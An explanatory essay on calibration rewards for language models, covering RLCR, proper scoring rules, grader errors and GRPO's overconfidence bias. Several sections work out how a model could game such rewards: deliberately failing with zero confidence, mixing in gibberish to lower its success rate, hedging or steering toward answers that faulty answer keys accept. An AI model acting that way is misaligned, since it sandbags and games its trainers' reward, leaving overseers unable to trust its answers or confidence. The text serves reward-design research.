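# How a language model can make its own correctness predictable through its answers, and which ways calibration rewards favour

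## Rewarding a model for judging its own answers

Much of a language model's skill at mathematics and factual questions comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program marks them, and answers that receive more reward become more likely. With calibration rewards, the model also gives a probability that its answer is right, and part of the reward depends on how accurate that probability is. The aim is for answers given with 90 per cent confidence to be right nine times in ten.

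But the model that judges the answer also wrote it, so it can get a better score for its confidence either by judging more accurately or by giving answers whose correctness is easier to predict.

### One question through training

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. Each question comes with eight paragraphs. The researchers kept both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest.

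One question from this adapted collection asks for the nationality of Jacques Sernas, an actor in the film *Fugitive in Trieste*. The paragraphs containing the answer were removed, and the rest only list films he appeared in. The RLCR model first reasons that the films are French and Italian, so Sernas may have been either. It then answers "French", briefly analyses what could be wrong with that answer, and gives a confidence of 0.4.

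Suppose the response had come up during training. The grader, here a simple program, checks whether the answer matches the answer key character for character. The key is "Lithuanian-born French", so the grader marks "French" wrong. RLCR gives a reward of 1 for an answer marked right and 0 for one marked wrong, minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. With a stated confidence of 0.4, the response gets 0 − 0.4², or −0.16. If the grader had accepted the answer, the reward would have been 1 − 0.6², or 0.64.

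The model generates 32 responses to the same question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, gives the arithmetic. If the reward depends only on correctness and the grader accepts 8 of the 32, the average reward is 0.25, so each accepted response is 0.75 above average and each rejected one is 0.25 below. If all 32 get the same mark, the model learns nothing from the question. With a calibration term, responses with the same mark can still get different rewards. Among 32 rejected responses, one with a confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01 and one with a confidence of 0.9 loses 0.81, so training favours the less confident one.

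Training makes a habit more frequent if it earns more reward than average for whatever reason, so the model doesn't have to plan any of this.

### Confidence, calibration and scoring

*Success probability*, written p, is the probability that the grader will mark the model's answer right, given what the model can know. If the model answers 100 questions on which its evidence is equally weak, and the grader accepts 40 of the answers, then p is 0.4 for each. Damani and colleagues concede in a footnote that, strictly, there is no such probability once the answer exists, because "French" either matches the key or does not. They reply that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain. *Stated confidence*, written q, is the number the model gives.

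*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers marked right. If the grader accepts 40 of the 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.4, the model is calibrated at that level. If it accepts only 25, the model is overconfident by 0.15. The usual summary, expected calibration error, is the average gap across ten bands of confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

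*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Random confidences give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. If two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer are in the correct order, so AUROC is 0.75.

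A model that states a confidence of 0.6 every time and gets 60 per cent of its answers right has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Damani and colleagues found something close to this when they tested a model trained only for correctness on CommonsenseQA, a set of easy multiple-choice questions. The model got 90.8 per cent right and always gave confidences between 85 and 100 per cent. Its calibration error was a respectable 0.09, but its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level, and the researchers attributed the good calibration to coincidence.

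A *proper scoring rule* scores stated probabilities so that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. One example is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, where lower is better. If the true probability is 0.4, the expected score is 0.24 for stating 0.4, 0.49 for stating 0.9, and 0.40 for stating 0. The squaring is necessary because with the absolute difference, stating 0.4 would average 0.48 and stating 0 only 0.40, which would reward a false claim of certainty.

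### What correctness alone teaches

Stated confidence doesn't affect a correctness-only reward. A lucky guess earns 1, the same as a sound derivation, and "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a confident error. "So the model naturally learns to guess when it is unsure," Damani said in *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, a news article from MIT's computer science department. On HotpotQA, the model trained with this reward got 63 per cent of its answers right but gave nearly all of them a confidence between 0.9 and 1, so its calibration error was 0.37, about the same as if it had claimed certainty every time.

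Correctness-only training did not cause the model's overconfidence on HotpotQA. The calibration error there was 0.53 before any reinforcement learning, and it fell because accuracy rose from 39.7 to 63 per cent, without the model's confidence coming down. On six other datasets, where accuracy barely moved, the average error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Puri's remark in the MIT article that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration fits those six datasets better than it fits HotpotQA. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes models becoming excessively confident in wrong answers under correctness-only training, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) cites evidence of overconfidence in models with and without such training. The safest reading is that correctness-only training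 leaves overconfidence in place and sometimes adds to it. With the calibration term, the error on HotpotQA fell to 0.03 at nearly the same accuracy, 62.1 per cent.

### True, and marked right

Sernas was French, and the answer key contains that word, but an exact-match grader still marks the answer "French" wrong. The reward depends only on the mark, not on whether the answer is true, so p is the probability that the grader will mark the answer right. A confidence of 0.4 was too low for a true answer, but training still pushes it down because the answer was marked wrong.

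Such cases are common. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based graders for mathematics are right at least 99 per cent of the time when they accept an answer, but they accept only 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers on average, and only 35 to 58 per cent on general science questions. *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5 per cent of the answers one mathematics grader had rejected were correct. Answer keys also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found wrong reference solutions for 11 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. Some errors favour the model. One grader in their survey accepts answers that are off by one when the reference number is 10,000 or larger.

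*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) notes that a grader which rejects a correct answer penalises behaviour that training ought to reward. When the reward includes a calibration term, a model that becomes well calibrated to a faulty grader has learned the grader's errors as well as the subject. Damani and colleagues found that grader errors could make training on mathematics unstable, and they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly.

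### A forecaster that makes its own weather

Glenn Brier published his score in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950 as a way to check weather forecasts. An honest forecaster who gives a 0.9 chance of rain loses 0.09 on average, and one who gives a 0.4 chance loses 0.24. A forecaster in a steady climate will therefore outscore an equally skilled colleague in a changeable one, though neither can change the climate.

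The mathematics of scoring rules rests on the assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the predicted event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which states it outright. They study cases where the forecast does influence the event, such as when a forecast of rising infections leads a government to impose social distancing and the rise doesn't happen. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that in such cases a proper scoring rule can give an expert a reason to manipulate the world with a prediction.

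A language model under a calibration reward is in a slightly different position, because it can affect the grader's verdict through the answer it writes, though not through the confidence it states. Once the answer is written, the Brier score works as intended and an accurate confidence is still the best one to state, but the classical theory does not address which answer the model should write.

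The model cannot improve its score by taking easier questions, because the researchers fix the prompts in advance. In the adapted HotpotQA set, they deliberately made a third of the questions nearly impossible to answer. The model can change only its output, and it could make the correctness of that output more predictable in five main ways. It can fail on purpose or decline to answer, and state a confidence of zero. It can give the conventional answer, meaning the one that most sources, or most of its own attempts, would give. It can hedge or claim less, writing "European" where it might have written "French". It can put the answer in a format that the grader reads reliably, such as a bare number. And it can reason in fewer steps, which leaves fewer places where an unnoticed mistake could decide the mark.

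Not all of this is gaming, because a reward for correctness alone already favours conventional answers and readable formats to some extent. The conventional answer is often correct, and a readable format keeps correct answers from being rejected. It is hard to find out what the calibration term adds.

### A precedent in small networks

Some experimental evidence from outside language models supports the general idea that a system under pressure to predict itself may become easier to predict. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small neural networks to perform a classification task and, at the same time, to predict the activations (internal numerical values) of some of their own layers. The training objective added the classification error to a weighted squared difference between predicted and actual activations. Both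 the predictions and the activations depend on the network's weights, so training could reduce the difference by improving the predictions or by making the activations simpler.

The researchers used three tasks: recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), recognising objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10), and telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones (IMDB). To make the comparison fair, they removed the extra outputs before measuring complexity in two ways. The first measure was the spread of the weights in the final layer. A narrow spread means that many weights are near zero and have little effect. The second was the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many dimensions a trained network effectively uses.

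Self-prediction lowered both measures on all three tasks. The second measure also fell further as the researchers emphasised self-prediction more, except in the smallest digit networks at the highest levels of emphasis, which failed to learn the digits properly. The spread of weights followed that pattern less regularly on the photographs. Accuracy mostly stayed level or dropped slightly, but it rose slightly on the film reviews.

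The interpretation of this is less clear. In a discussion under *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, the researchers' own post about the work, a commenter suggested that the network might always guess zero while training shrinks the activations towards zero, which would make self-prediction an ordinary simplifying penalty. The researchers answered that the mathematics of their objective is richer than that, but agreed that they still had to run the comparison. A later paper, *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), presents the claim that a network simplifies itself as it learns to predict itself as a hypothesis. The commenter's scenario is at least as interesting for calibration rewards as that hypothesis, because a network that shrinks its activations to make them predictable resembles a model that gives a worthless answer with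 a confidence of zero.

The resemblance has limits. These networks predicted their own activations, which training could change freely as long as the classifications stayed accurate, while a language model under a calibration reward predicts the verdict of an outside grader with a fixed answer key. The complexity measures also concern only the networks' weights, and no one checked whether their outputs became more conventional or more cautious. The researchers stress that the tasks were simple, and whether the effect survives in larger models is an open question.

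The nearest evidence from a language model shows no such drift. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain its own behaviour, for instance by reporting whether its answer to a question would change if a hint were removed. The explanations came to match the model's current behaviour better than they matched the earlier behaviour used to create the training examples. The researchers ruled out that the behaviour had merely become easier for any outside explainer to learn. But their training included a penalty that kept the model's behaviour close to the original, so it could have drifted only slightly. Damani and colleagues used no such penalty in RLCR.

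## What the reward pays for each level of success probability

Suppose a model has learned to state its confidence honestly, so that q always equals p. Its expected reward then depends only on p, which depends on the answer the model writes. A curve of expected reward against p shows which answers training will favour.

The calibration-only reward is simply minus the Brier score. The grader accepts the answer with probability p, and the model then loses (1 − p)². Otherwise it loses p². On average this comes to

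−p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p).

The reward is highest, at 0, when the model's answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and lowest, at −0.25, when p = 0.5. A model whose best answer has a 0.3 chance of being right can therefore raise its reward by giving an answer that is less likely to be right.

RLCR adds 1 for every right answer, which is worth p on average:

p − p(1 − p) = p².

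This curve rises all the way from 0 to 1 only because the Brier term has no more weight than the correctness term. If the Brier term has weight k, the expected reward is p − kp(1 − p), which has a slope of 1 − k at p = 0. For any k above 1, the curve falls at first, reaches its lowest point at p = (k − 1)/(2k), and returns to zero at p = (k − 1)/k. With k = 2, the lowest point is −0.125, at p = 1/4, and the expected reward is negative for every p between 0 and 1/2.

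Another common proper scoring rule, log loss, penalizes the model by −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With a reward of 1 for being right, the expected reward when q = p is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is negative for p between 0 and about 0.648, and lowest, at −0.31, near p = 0.27.

| Reward, with honest confidence | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
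|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Brier score only | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Correctness minus log loss | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

Under every reward in the table, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns 0. In the last two rows, that is more than an honest attempt at any hard question earns on average. With twice the Brier score, a model at p = 0.3 still gains by improving its answer slightly, because the expected reward rises with p there, but it gains more by giving up.

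RLCR never rewards a model more for giving up, but it gives little reward for answers that are unlikely to be correct. Raising the probability of success from 0 to 0.1 raises the expected reward by 0.1 under the correctness-only reward, but by only 0.01 under RLCR.

### The RLCR theorem

Damani and colleagues proved that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the success probability p. They also proved that, among answers with q = p, the one with the highest p has the highest expected reward.

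The proof covers a whole family of rewards of the form λc − S(q, c). Here c is the grader's mark, 1 or 0, and λ is the bonus for a right answer. S is a proper scoring rule written as a penalty, so that lower is better. The first part holds for every such reward. The second holds if and only if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p between 0 and 1.

The first part follows almost directly from the definitions. The bonus doesn't depend on q, so q affects the reward only through the penalty, and a proper scoring rule's expected penalty is lowest at q = p.

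For the second part, write the expected reward under honest confidence as

W(p) = λp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0).

An increase in p changes W in two ways. It makes a right answer more likely, and it raises the confidence that the model states. The second change has no effect to first order, because q = p already minimises the expected penalty, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. In symbols, pS′(p, 1) + (1 − p)S′(p, 0) = 0, where S′ is the derivative with respect to stated confidence. That leaves

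W′(p) = λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)],

and W never falls exactly when this is never negative. (The published proof has sign errors in its definition of W and in its last line, but the conclusion is correct.)

The bracket is the extra calibration penalty for being right instead of wrong at a given confidence. A model that states a confidence of 0.1 has a Brier penalty of 0.81 if it is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. If the bonus is smaller than that difference, the model does better by making sure it fails.

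For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0. A bonus of 1 is just enough to offset this, so RLCR gives the Brier term the largest weight the theorem allows. For log loss, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus can offset it for every p.

### A test for any reward

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues consider a more general reward, which gives f(q) for a right answer with stated confidence q and g(q) for a wrong one. They call the reward non-hackable if f rises with q while g falls, honest confidence maximises the expected reward, and the expected reward under honest confidence rises with p. A weak version of the definition also allows these quantities to stay level, as they do under the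 correctness-only reward.

Their theorem says that a scheme is weakly non-hackable if and only if

- f′(q)/(q − 1) and g′(q)/q are the same function of q,
- that function is never positive, and
- f is at least as large as g as q approaches 0.

The first condition comes from requiring honesty to maximize expected reward. If the model is right with probability p and states confidence q, its expected reward is pf(q) + (1 − p)g(q), and the slope of this in q must be zero at q = p. Given this condition, the expected reward for honest answers changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), the reward for being right minus the reward for being wrong. The second condition means that f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, so this gap is smallest at zero confidence and only needs to be checked there.

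RLCR only just passes, because a right answer and a wrong one both get a reward of 0 when the stated confidence is 0. If the Brier penalty were doubled, a right answer at zero confidence would get −1 and a wrong one 0. With log loss instead of the Brier score, the right answer would get minus infinity.

This condition is equivalent to the one in the RLCR theorem, though the paper presents the result as a generalisation because the bonus for being right may now vary with confidence. Setting S(q, 1) = λ − f(q) and S(q, 0) = −g(q) absorbs the varying bonus into the scoring rule, and f ≥ g then becomes the RLCR condition. The new version adds a much quicker test and a recipe for building safe rewards.

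Tan and colleagues argue that a falling curve matters because a model can always choose to be less able. Suppose that its best answer has success probability c, and that some lower probability p receives a higher reward. The model can give its best answer a fraction p/c of the time and write gibberish otherwise. Its overall success probability is then exactly p, and it gets the higher reward by stating p.

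If the reward subtracts twice the Brier score, for example, an honest attempt at p = 0.2 earns −0.12 on average. A model that writes gibberish half the time and always states 0.1 earns −0.08. The model can identify its gibberish answers, so it can raise its average to −0.06 by stating 0 for those and 0.2 for the others. If it writes only gibberish and always states 0, it earns 0.

The recipe starts from a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold that the examiner announces. Answering has a higher expected score than declining when p is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model needs to be right three times in four to break even. Tan and colleagues, building on work by two other groups, take a weighted average of this score over all thresholds, with the model answering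 wherever its stated confidence exceeds t. Any choice of weights gives a weakly non-hackable reward, and every weakly non-hackable reward is such an average, apart from constants.

RLCR is the case where threshold t has weight 2(1 − t). The weights below q add up to 1 − (1 − q)², which is RLCR's reward for a right answer, and the penalties add up to −q², its reward for a wrong one. The theorem holds because stating a confidence amounts to entering every quiz whose threshold lies below it, and a model with a higher p does at least as well in each of those quizzes.

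Limiting how low the stated confidence can go can also make log loss safe. Tan and colleagues turned whole numbers from 0 to 100 into confidences, the lowest of which was 1/202, and gave log loss a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19. With that weight, the expected reward rises with p from 1/203 upwards, so it falls only where p is below the lowest confidence the model can state. Accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

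### Experts who can act

Economists and computer scientists encountered the same problem long before language models. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, give the example of a betting market on whether a terrorist attack will happen, which could encourage terrorism. A company's internal market on whether a product will ship on time could encourage sabotage, because an employee who bets on a delay could profit by causing one.

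They call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives no one a reason to act against the principal, the person who asked for the prediction, and they characterise all the proper scoring rules with that property. RLCR's reward is principal-aligned because of the bonus λ. Here the principal is whoever trains the model, the desired event is a right answer, and sabotage is deliberately giving a wrong one.

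This protection can be expensive with human experts. Shi and colleagues show that with n experts, a principal-aligned mechanism may have to pay on the order of n times as much as an ordinary one. A reward in training is only a number, so this cost doesn't arise.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. The principal follows the recommendation and pays the expert according to what happens. They ask which payments make the expert honest about both the recommendation and the prediction. A model trained with RLCR is in much the same position, with its answer as the action and its confidence as the prediction.

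### The value of knowing

The RLCR curve doesn't only rise. It also bends upwards, and this gives the model a second way to earn reward.

Two models that each get half their answers right can earn different rewards. The first can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so it states a confidence of 0.5 every time and earns 0.25 on average. The second can partly distinguish them. It states 0.9 for half its answers and 0.1 for the other half, and these match its actual success probabilities. It earns an average of 0.81 on the first half and 0.01 on the second, or 0.41 overall. Both models would earn 0.5 under the correctness-only reward, so the 0.16 difference comes entirely from the calibration term.

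If confidence is honest, the average RLCR reward equals accuracy squared plus the variance of p across answers. The reward therefore favours correct answers and answers whose chances of being correct the model can tell apart.

Any reward that makes honesty strictly the best policy, not just the Brier score, also favours information about one's own correctness. For any fixed q, the expected reward is a straight line in p, because it is a weighted average of two fixed values. Under RLCR the line is 2qp − q². A model that states its confidence honestly is always on the highest of these lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards, which is why the reward favours such information. The correctness-only reward has the same line for every q, so it doesn't bend and doesn't favour that information.

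The scoring rule determines at which probabilities extra information is most valuable. Suppose a model's answers all seem to have a 0.9 chance of being correct, and it learns to split them into two equal groups, one certain to be correct and one with a 0.8 chance. Under the Brier score, this raises the average reward by 0.01, the same as splitting answers at 0.5 into equal groups at 0.6 and 0.4. Under log loss, the first split adds 0.07 and the second adds 0.02, so log loss rewards distinctions near certainty more than distinctions near 0.5.

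The literature on paid experts treats this as an advantage. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* uses the fact that such rules reward greater expertise as well as honesty. It describes how a decision maker can use one as a contract that leads the expert to gather the right amount of information, although designing it requires knowing a good deal about the expert's costs. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, look for the rule that most increases the payoff of a forecaster who makes an effort to refine an initial belief. They find that standard rules, including the quadratic rule behind the Brier score, can be very far from the best.

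Damani and colleagues report that their RLCR model had an accuracy of 62.1 per cent and a Brier score of 0.21 on HotpotQA, which gives an average reward of about 0.41. A model with the same accuracy would have averaged 0.39 if it had stated a confidence of 0.621 every time, and 0.62 if it had stated 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. The trained model therefore achieved only about a tenth of the possible gain from telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that stated its overall accuracy as its confidence every time would need to be right 79 per cent of the time to average 0.62.

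A weather forecaster can get this kind of gain only by learning more about the weather. A language model can get it in two ways, which the formula rewards equally. It can learn more about the answer it was going to give anyway, for example by checking it, which leaves its accuracy unchanged, or it can instead give an answer that is easier to judge.

### When the model misjudges its chances

So far the model has always stated its true success probability. If it states some other q, the expected reward under RLCR is the straight line from before, which can also be written as

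2qp − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward falls by the square of the model's error in estimating its success probability, which can reverse the theorem's ranking. Suppose a model can choose between two answers. The first has a success probability of 0.70, which the model misjudges by 0.3. The second has a success probability of 0.65, which the model misjudges by only 0.05. The first earns 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40 and the second 0.4225 − 0.0025 = 0.42. Training therefore favours the second, although it is more often wrong and the correctness-only reward would favour the first.

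Only a large error reverses the ranking at that level. Even if the model's confidence in the 0.65 answer is exactly right, its confidence in the 0.70 answer has to be off by more than 0.26. On hard questions, a much smaller error is enough. Between answers with success probabilities of 0.15 and 0.10, an error of 0.12 on the better one reverses the ranking. If the calibration term leads models towards answers whose correctness is easier to predict, the effect should be strongest where the model rarely succeeds.

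An honest attempt earns less than a deliberate failure with zero confidence when the stated confidence is more than twice the success probability. The attempt's expected reward, 2qp − q², equals q(2p − q), which is then negative, while the deliberate failure earns 0. Untrained models are often that overconfident. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B began with an accuracy of 39.7 per cent and a Brier score of 0.53, so its average reward under RLCR would have been −0.13. Failing every question with zero confidence would have raised this to 0, but giving the same answers with a constant confidence of 0.4 would have raised it to 0.16 with no loss of accuracy.

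Under RLCR, an estimate that is 0.2 too high lowers the expected reward by the same amount as one that is 0.2 too low. Other safe rewards lack this symmetry. Tan and colleagues tested one, the Brier-log hybrid, which gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If p is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13 under the hybrid and stating 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05, whereas under RLCR each lowers it by 0.04. The hybrid therefore penalises overestimating an answer with a hidden flaw more than underestimating one that is better than it looks.

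The researchers ranked eight safe rewards from the lightest to the heaviest penalty for overconfidence and trained three small models with them. The models' confidence mostly followed that order, except for Qwen3-4B on a set of difficult mathematics problems. The researchers attributed this exception to the many responses in an invalid format.

### Choices before the final answer

The theorem compares final answers, given the information the model has when it states its confidence. It doesn't cover the earlier choices that determine this information, such as which method to use or how much to check.

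In another invented example, one way of working gets 60 per cent of answers right but gives no insight into which they are, so its average RLCR reward is 0.6² = 0.36. A second way gets only 55 per cent right, but half its answers have a known success probability of 0.9 and the other half a known 0.2, so its average reward is (0.81 + 0.04)/2 = 0.425. RLCR therefore favours the second way, although a correctness-only reward would favour the first. This is consistent with both parts of the theorem, because whichever way of working the model has used, it still does best to give the most probable answer and state its true chance of being right.

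In principle, the model could give up a lot of accuracy this way. A method that always reveals whether the answer is right gets an average reward equal to its accuracy, while one that reveals nothing gets its accuracy squared. A fully revealing method with 37 per cent accuracy therefore scores higher than an unrevealing one with 60 per cent (0.37 against 0.36). The model could give up at most 25 percentage points, when the unrevealing method is right half the time. Damani and colleagues write that the calibration term "comes at no cost in accuracy", but the theorem shows this only for the choice among final answers, not for the whole response.

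The format of RLCR responses widens the gap slightly. The analysis comes after the answer, so the model chooses its answer before it has the results of the analysis. An answer that the analysis can test may therefore get a higher reward than a slightly more probable answer that it can't test. The 60 and 55 per cent in the example could also describe two answers to the same question. The model might also choose a less detailed answer to be more certain that it's correct.

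Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* describes a closely related problem. An expert predicts the consequences of several possible actions, and a principal uses the predictions to choose one. An expert that aims only to predict accurately has a reason to steer the principal towards the action with the most predictable consequences, whether or not that action is the best. Hudson removes this incentive by having several experts compete in a zero-sum game, where one gains only what the others lose.

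The responses that RLCR generates to the same question also compete in a sense, because training favours those with above-average rewards. But the grader marks each response on its own answer, so a response can still earn an above-average reward by giving an answer whose correctness is easier to predict. Chan took another approach and constructed a class of scoring rules that gives experts no reason to manipulate the world their predictions influence.

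Experiments are needed to show how often a real model has the chance to exchange accuracy for insight. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on HotpotQA was less than one percentage point lower after RLCR than after correctness-only training. If it exchanged accuracy for insight there, the exchanges were small or rare.

### When training misses the optimum

These curves show what the reward favours in expectation, but a training algorithm may optimise something slightly different. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found a case where a standard algorithm turns a proper scoring rule into an incentive for overconfidence.

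The algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, where a group is all the responses to the same prompt, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Damani and colleagues used GRPO for RLCR but left out the division.

To see what the division does, suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening. Half the responses in a group state 0.7 and the other half 0.9, and the reward is minus the Brier score. If the event happens, the honest responses get −0.09 and the overconfident ones −0.01, so the overconfident ones are 0.04 above average. If it doesn't happen, they get −0.49 and −0.81, so the overconfident ones are 0.16 below average. Over many such prompts, the overconfident responses score 0.02 below the group average, since 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02.

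Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.04 when the event happens and 0.16 when it doesn't, puts the overconfident responses one unit above average in the first case and one unit below in the second. On average they come out 0.4 ahead. The division removes the size of the penalty, so all that matters is which response came closer, and the more extreme one comes closer most of the time. As the responses become more confident, the gap between the two standard deviations widens, so the bias reinforces itself.

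Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on artificial data with known probabilities. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of positive answers, and trained a minimal model to state a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. The reward was the log-likelihood of the observed answer. GRPO drove the stated probability to 0.99 in every category with a true rate above one half and to 0.01 in every category with a rate below it. The calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.002 without the division. Two other common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, did about as well as GRPO without the division.

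The effect also appeared when the researchers trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on results from real experiments to predict whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. Its calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and at most 0.04 with the other three methods. All four methods had about the same accuracy when a prediction counted as correct if its probability was on the right side of one half, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

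These experiments differ from RLCR in that the reward was logarithmic and the model predicted an external event, so it had no answer to choose and all responses in a group shared the same outcome. For the Brier score, the researchers only calculated the size of the bias, which followed a similar pattern, and left a formal treatment for later work. Under RLCR, responses to one question may contain different answers with different marks. But when they all give the same answer, they share one mark and the argument still applies.

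The division could therefore change which answers a calibration reward favours. If a model states only 0 or 1, its expected reward under RLCR is 0 when it states 0 and 2p − 1 when it states 1. The smooth curve p² becomes a line that stays at zero up to p = 0.5 and then climbs steeply. Below 0.5, a model would gain nothing by attempting an answer, even though the reward satisfies the theorem. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues trained without the division, so this bias can't explain their results.

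## Conventional and consensus answers

Suppose a question asks who invented a certain device, and most people would name a celebrated inventor. The model's evidence supports a 0.55 chance that an obscure engineer was first and a 0.45 chance that the celebrated inventor was. Whoever wrote the answer key relied on common opinion, so there is a 0.8 chance that the key lists the celebrated inventor and a 0.2 chance that it lists the engineer.

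The engineer is the answer most likely to be true, but the grader is most likely to accept the celebrated inventor. Most people also name the inventor, although the accepted answer could differ from the popular one if specialists had written the answer key. The model's most frequent answer may be a third person, whom it might name in sixty of a hundred responses because that name often appears near the device in its training text.

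Naming the celebrated inventor earns more on average than naming the engineer under both rewards, with 0.80 against 0.20 for correctness only and 0.64 against 0.04 for RLCR with accurate confidence. If the key always recorded the truth, naming the engineer would earn more under both, with 0.55 against 0.45 for correctness only and 0.30 against 0.20 for RLCR. So the error in the key determines which answer earns more, and the calibration term doesn't change that ranking as long as confidence is accurate.

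The calibration term doesn't strengthen the preference either. The difference between p₁² and p₂² is (p₁ − p₂)(p₁ + p₂), so RLCR multiplies the correctness-only gap by the sum of the two success probabilities. In the example, the sum is 1 and the gap is 0.60 under both rewards. With more candidates, the sum is smaller. For answers with success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, it is 0.5, so the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05. The gap can grow only if the grader might accept both answers, because then the sum can exceed 1.

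The calibration term does change the stated confidence. The model learns to state 0.8 for an answer that has a 0.45 chance of being true, because stating 0.45 would lower its average reward from 0.64 to 0.52. A reader who takes the stated confidence as the chance that the answer is true gets a less probable answer and is too confident in it.

### Random errors and shared errors

Not every faulty key has this effect. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) took one set of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses to mathematics problems and calculated how training would change the model's weights under different marks. They compared the directions of these changes using the cosine between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposing ones.

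Flipping about 20 per cent of the marks at random did not change the direction. The estimated cosine was 1.01 (sampling error can push the estimate above 1). Flipping the same share by marking the longest right responses wrong and the shortest wrong ones right cut the cosine to 0.29. When this rule flipped 31 per cent of the marks, the cosine was −0.13, so training would have moved slightly away from correct answers.

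Random marking errors do little harm because they affect all answers alike. If a fifth of the marks are flipped, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the right answer still scores higher, though the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6. RLCR should keep the same ranking, but a calibrated model would never state a confidence below 0.2 or above 0.8. Errors that follow common opinion are more like the length rule, because they favour the same kind of answer on many questions. Wilson and colleagues didn't test an answer key with such errors, but they expect correct labels to matter most in fields with widely shared misconceptions.

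A model can also learn a faulty answer key without any sign of trouble during training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) corrupted the labels of up to 90 per cent of the training problems. A Llama model's training reward in mathematics stayed nearly the same whatever the share of wrong labels, but its results on new problems worsened once half the labels were wrong. The researchers interpreted this as overfitting to the errors. Under a calibration reward, such a model could look accurate and well calibrated when tested against the same faulty key.

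### When the calibration term could add to the pull

When a model's confidence is inaccurate, RLCR can favour an answer that is slightly less likely to be correct if the model's confidence in that answer is more accurate. So if a model's confidence is more accurate for familiar answers than for unusual ones, RLCR gives familiar answers an advantage that the correctness-only reward doesn't.

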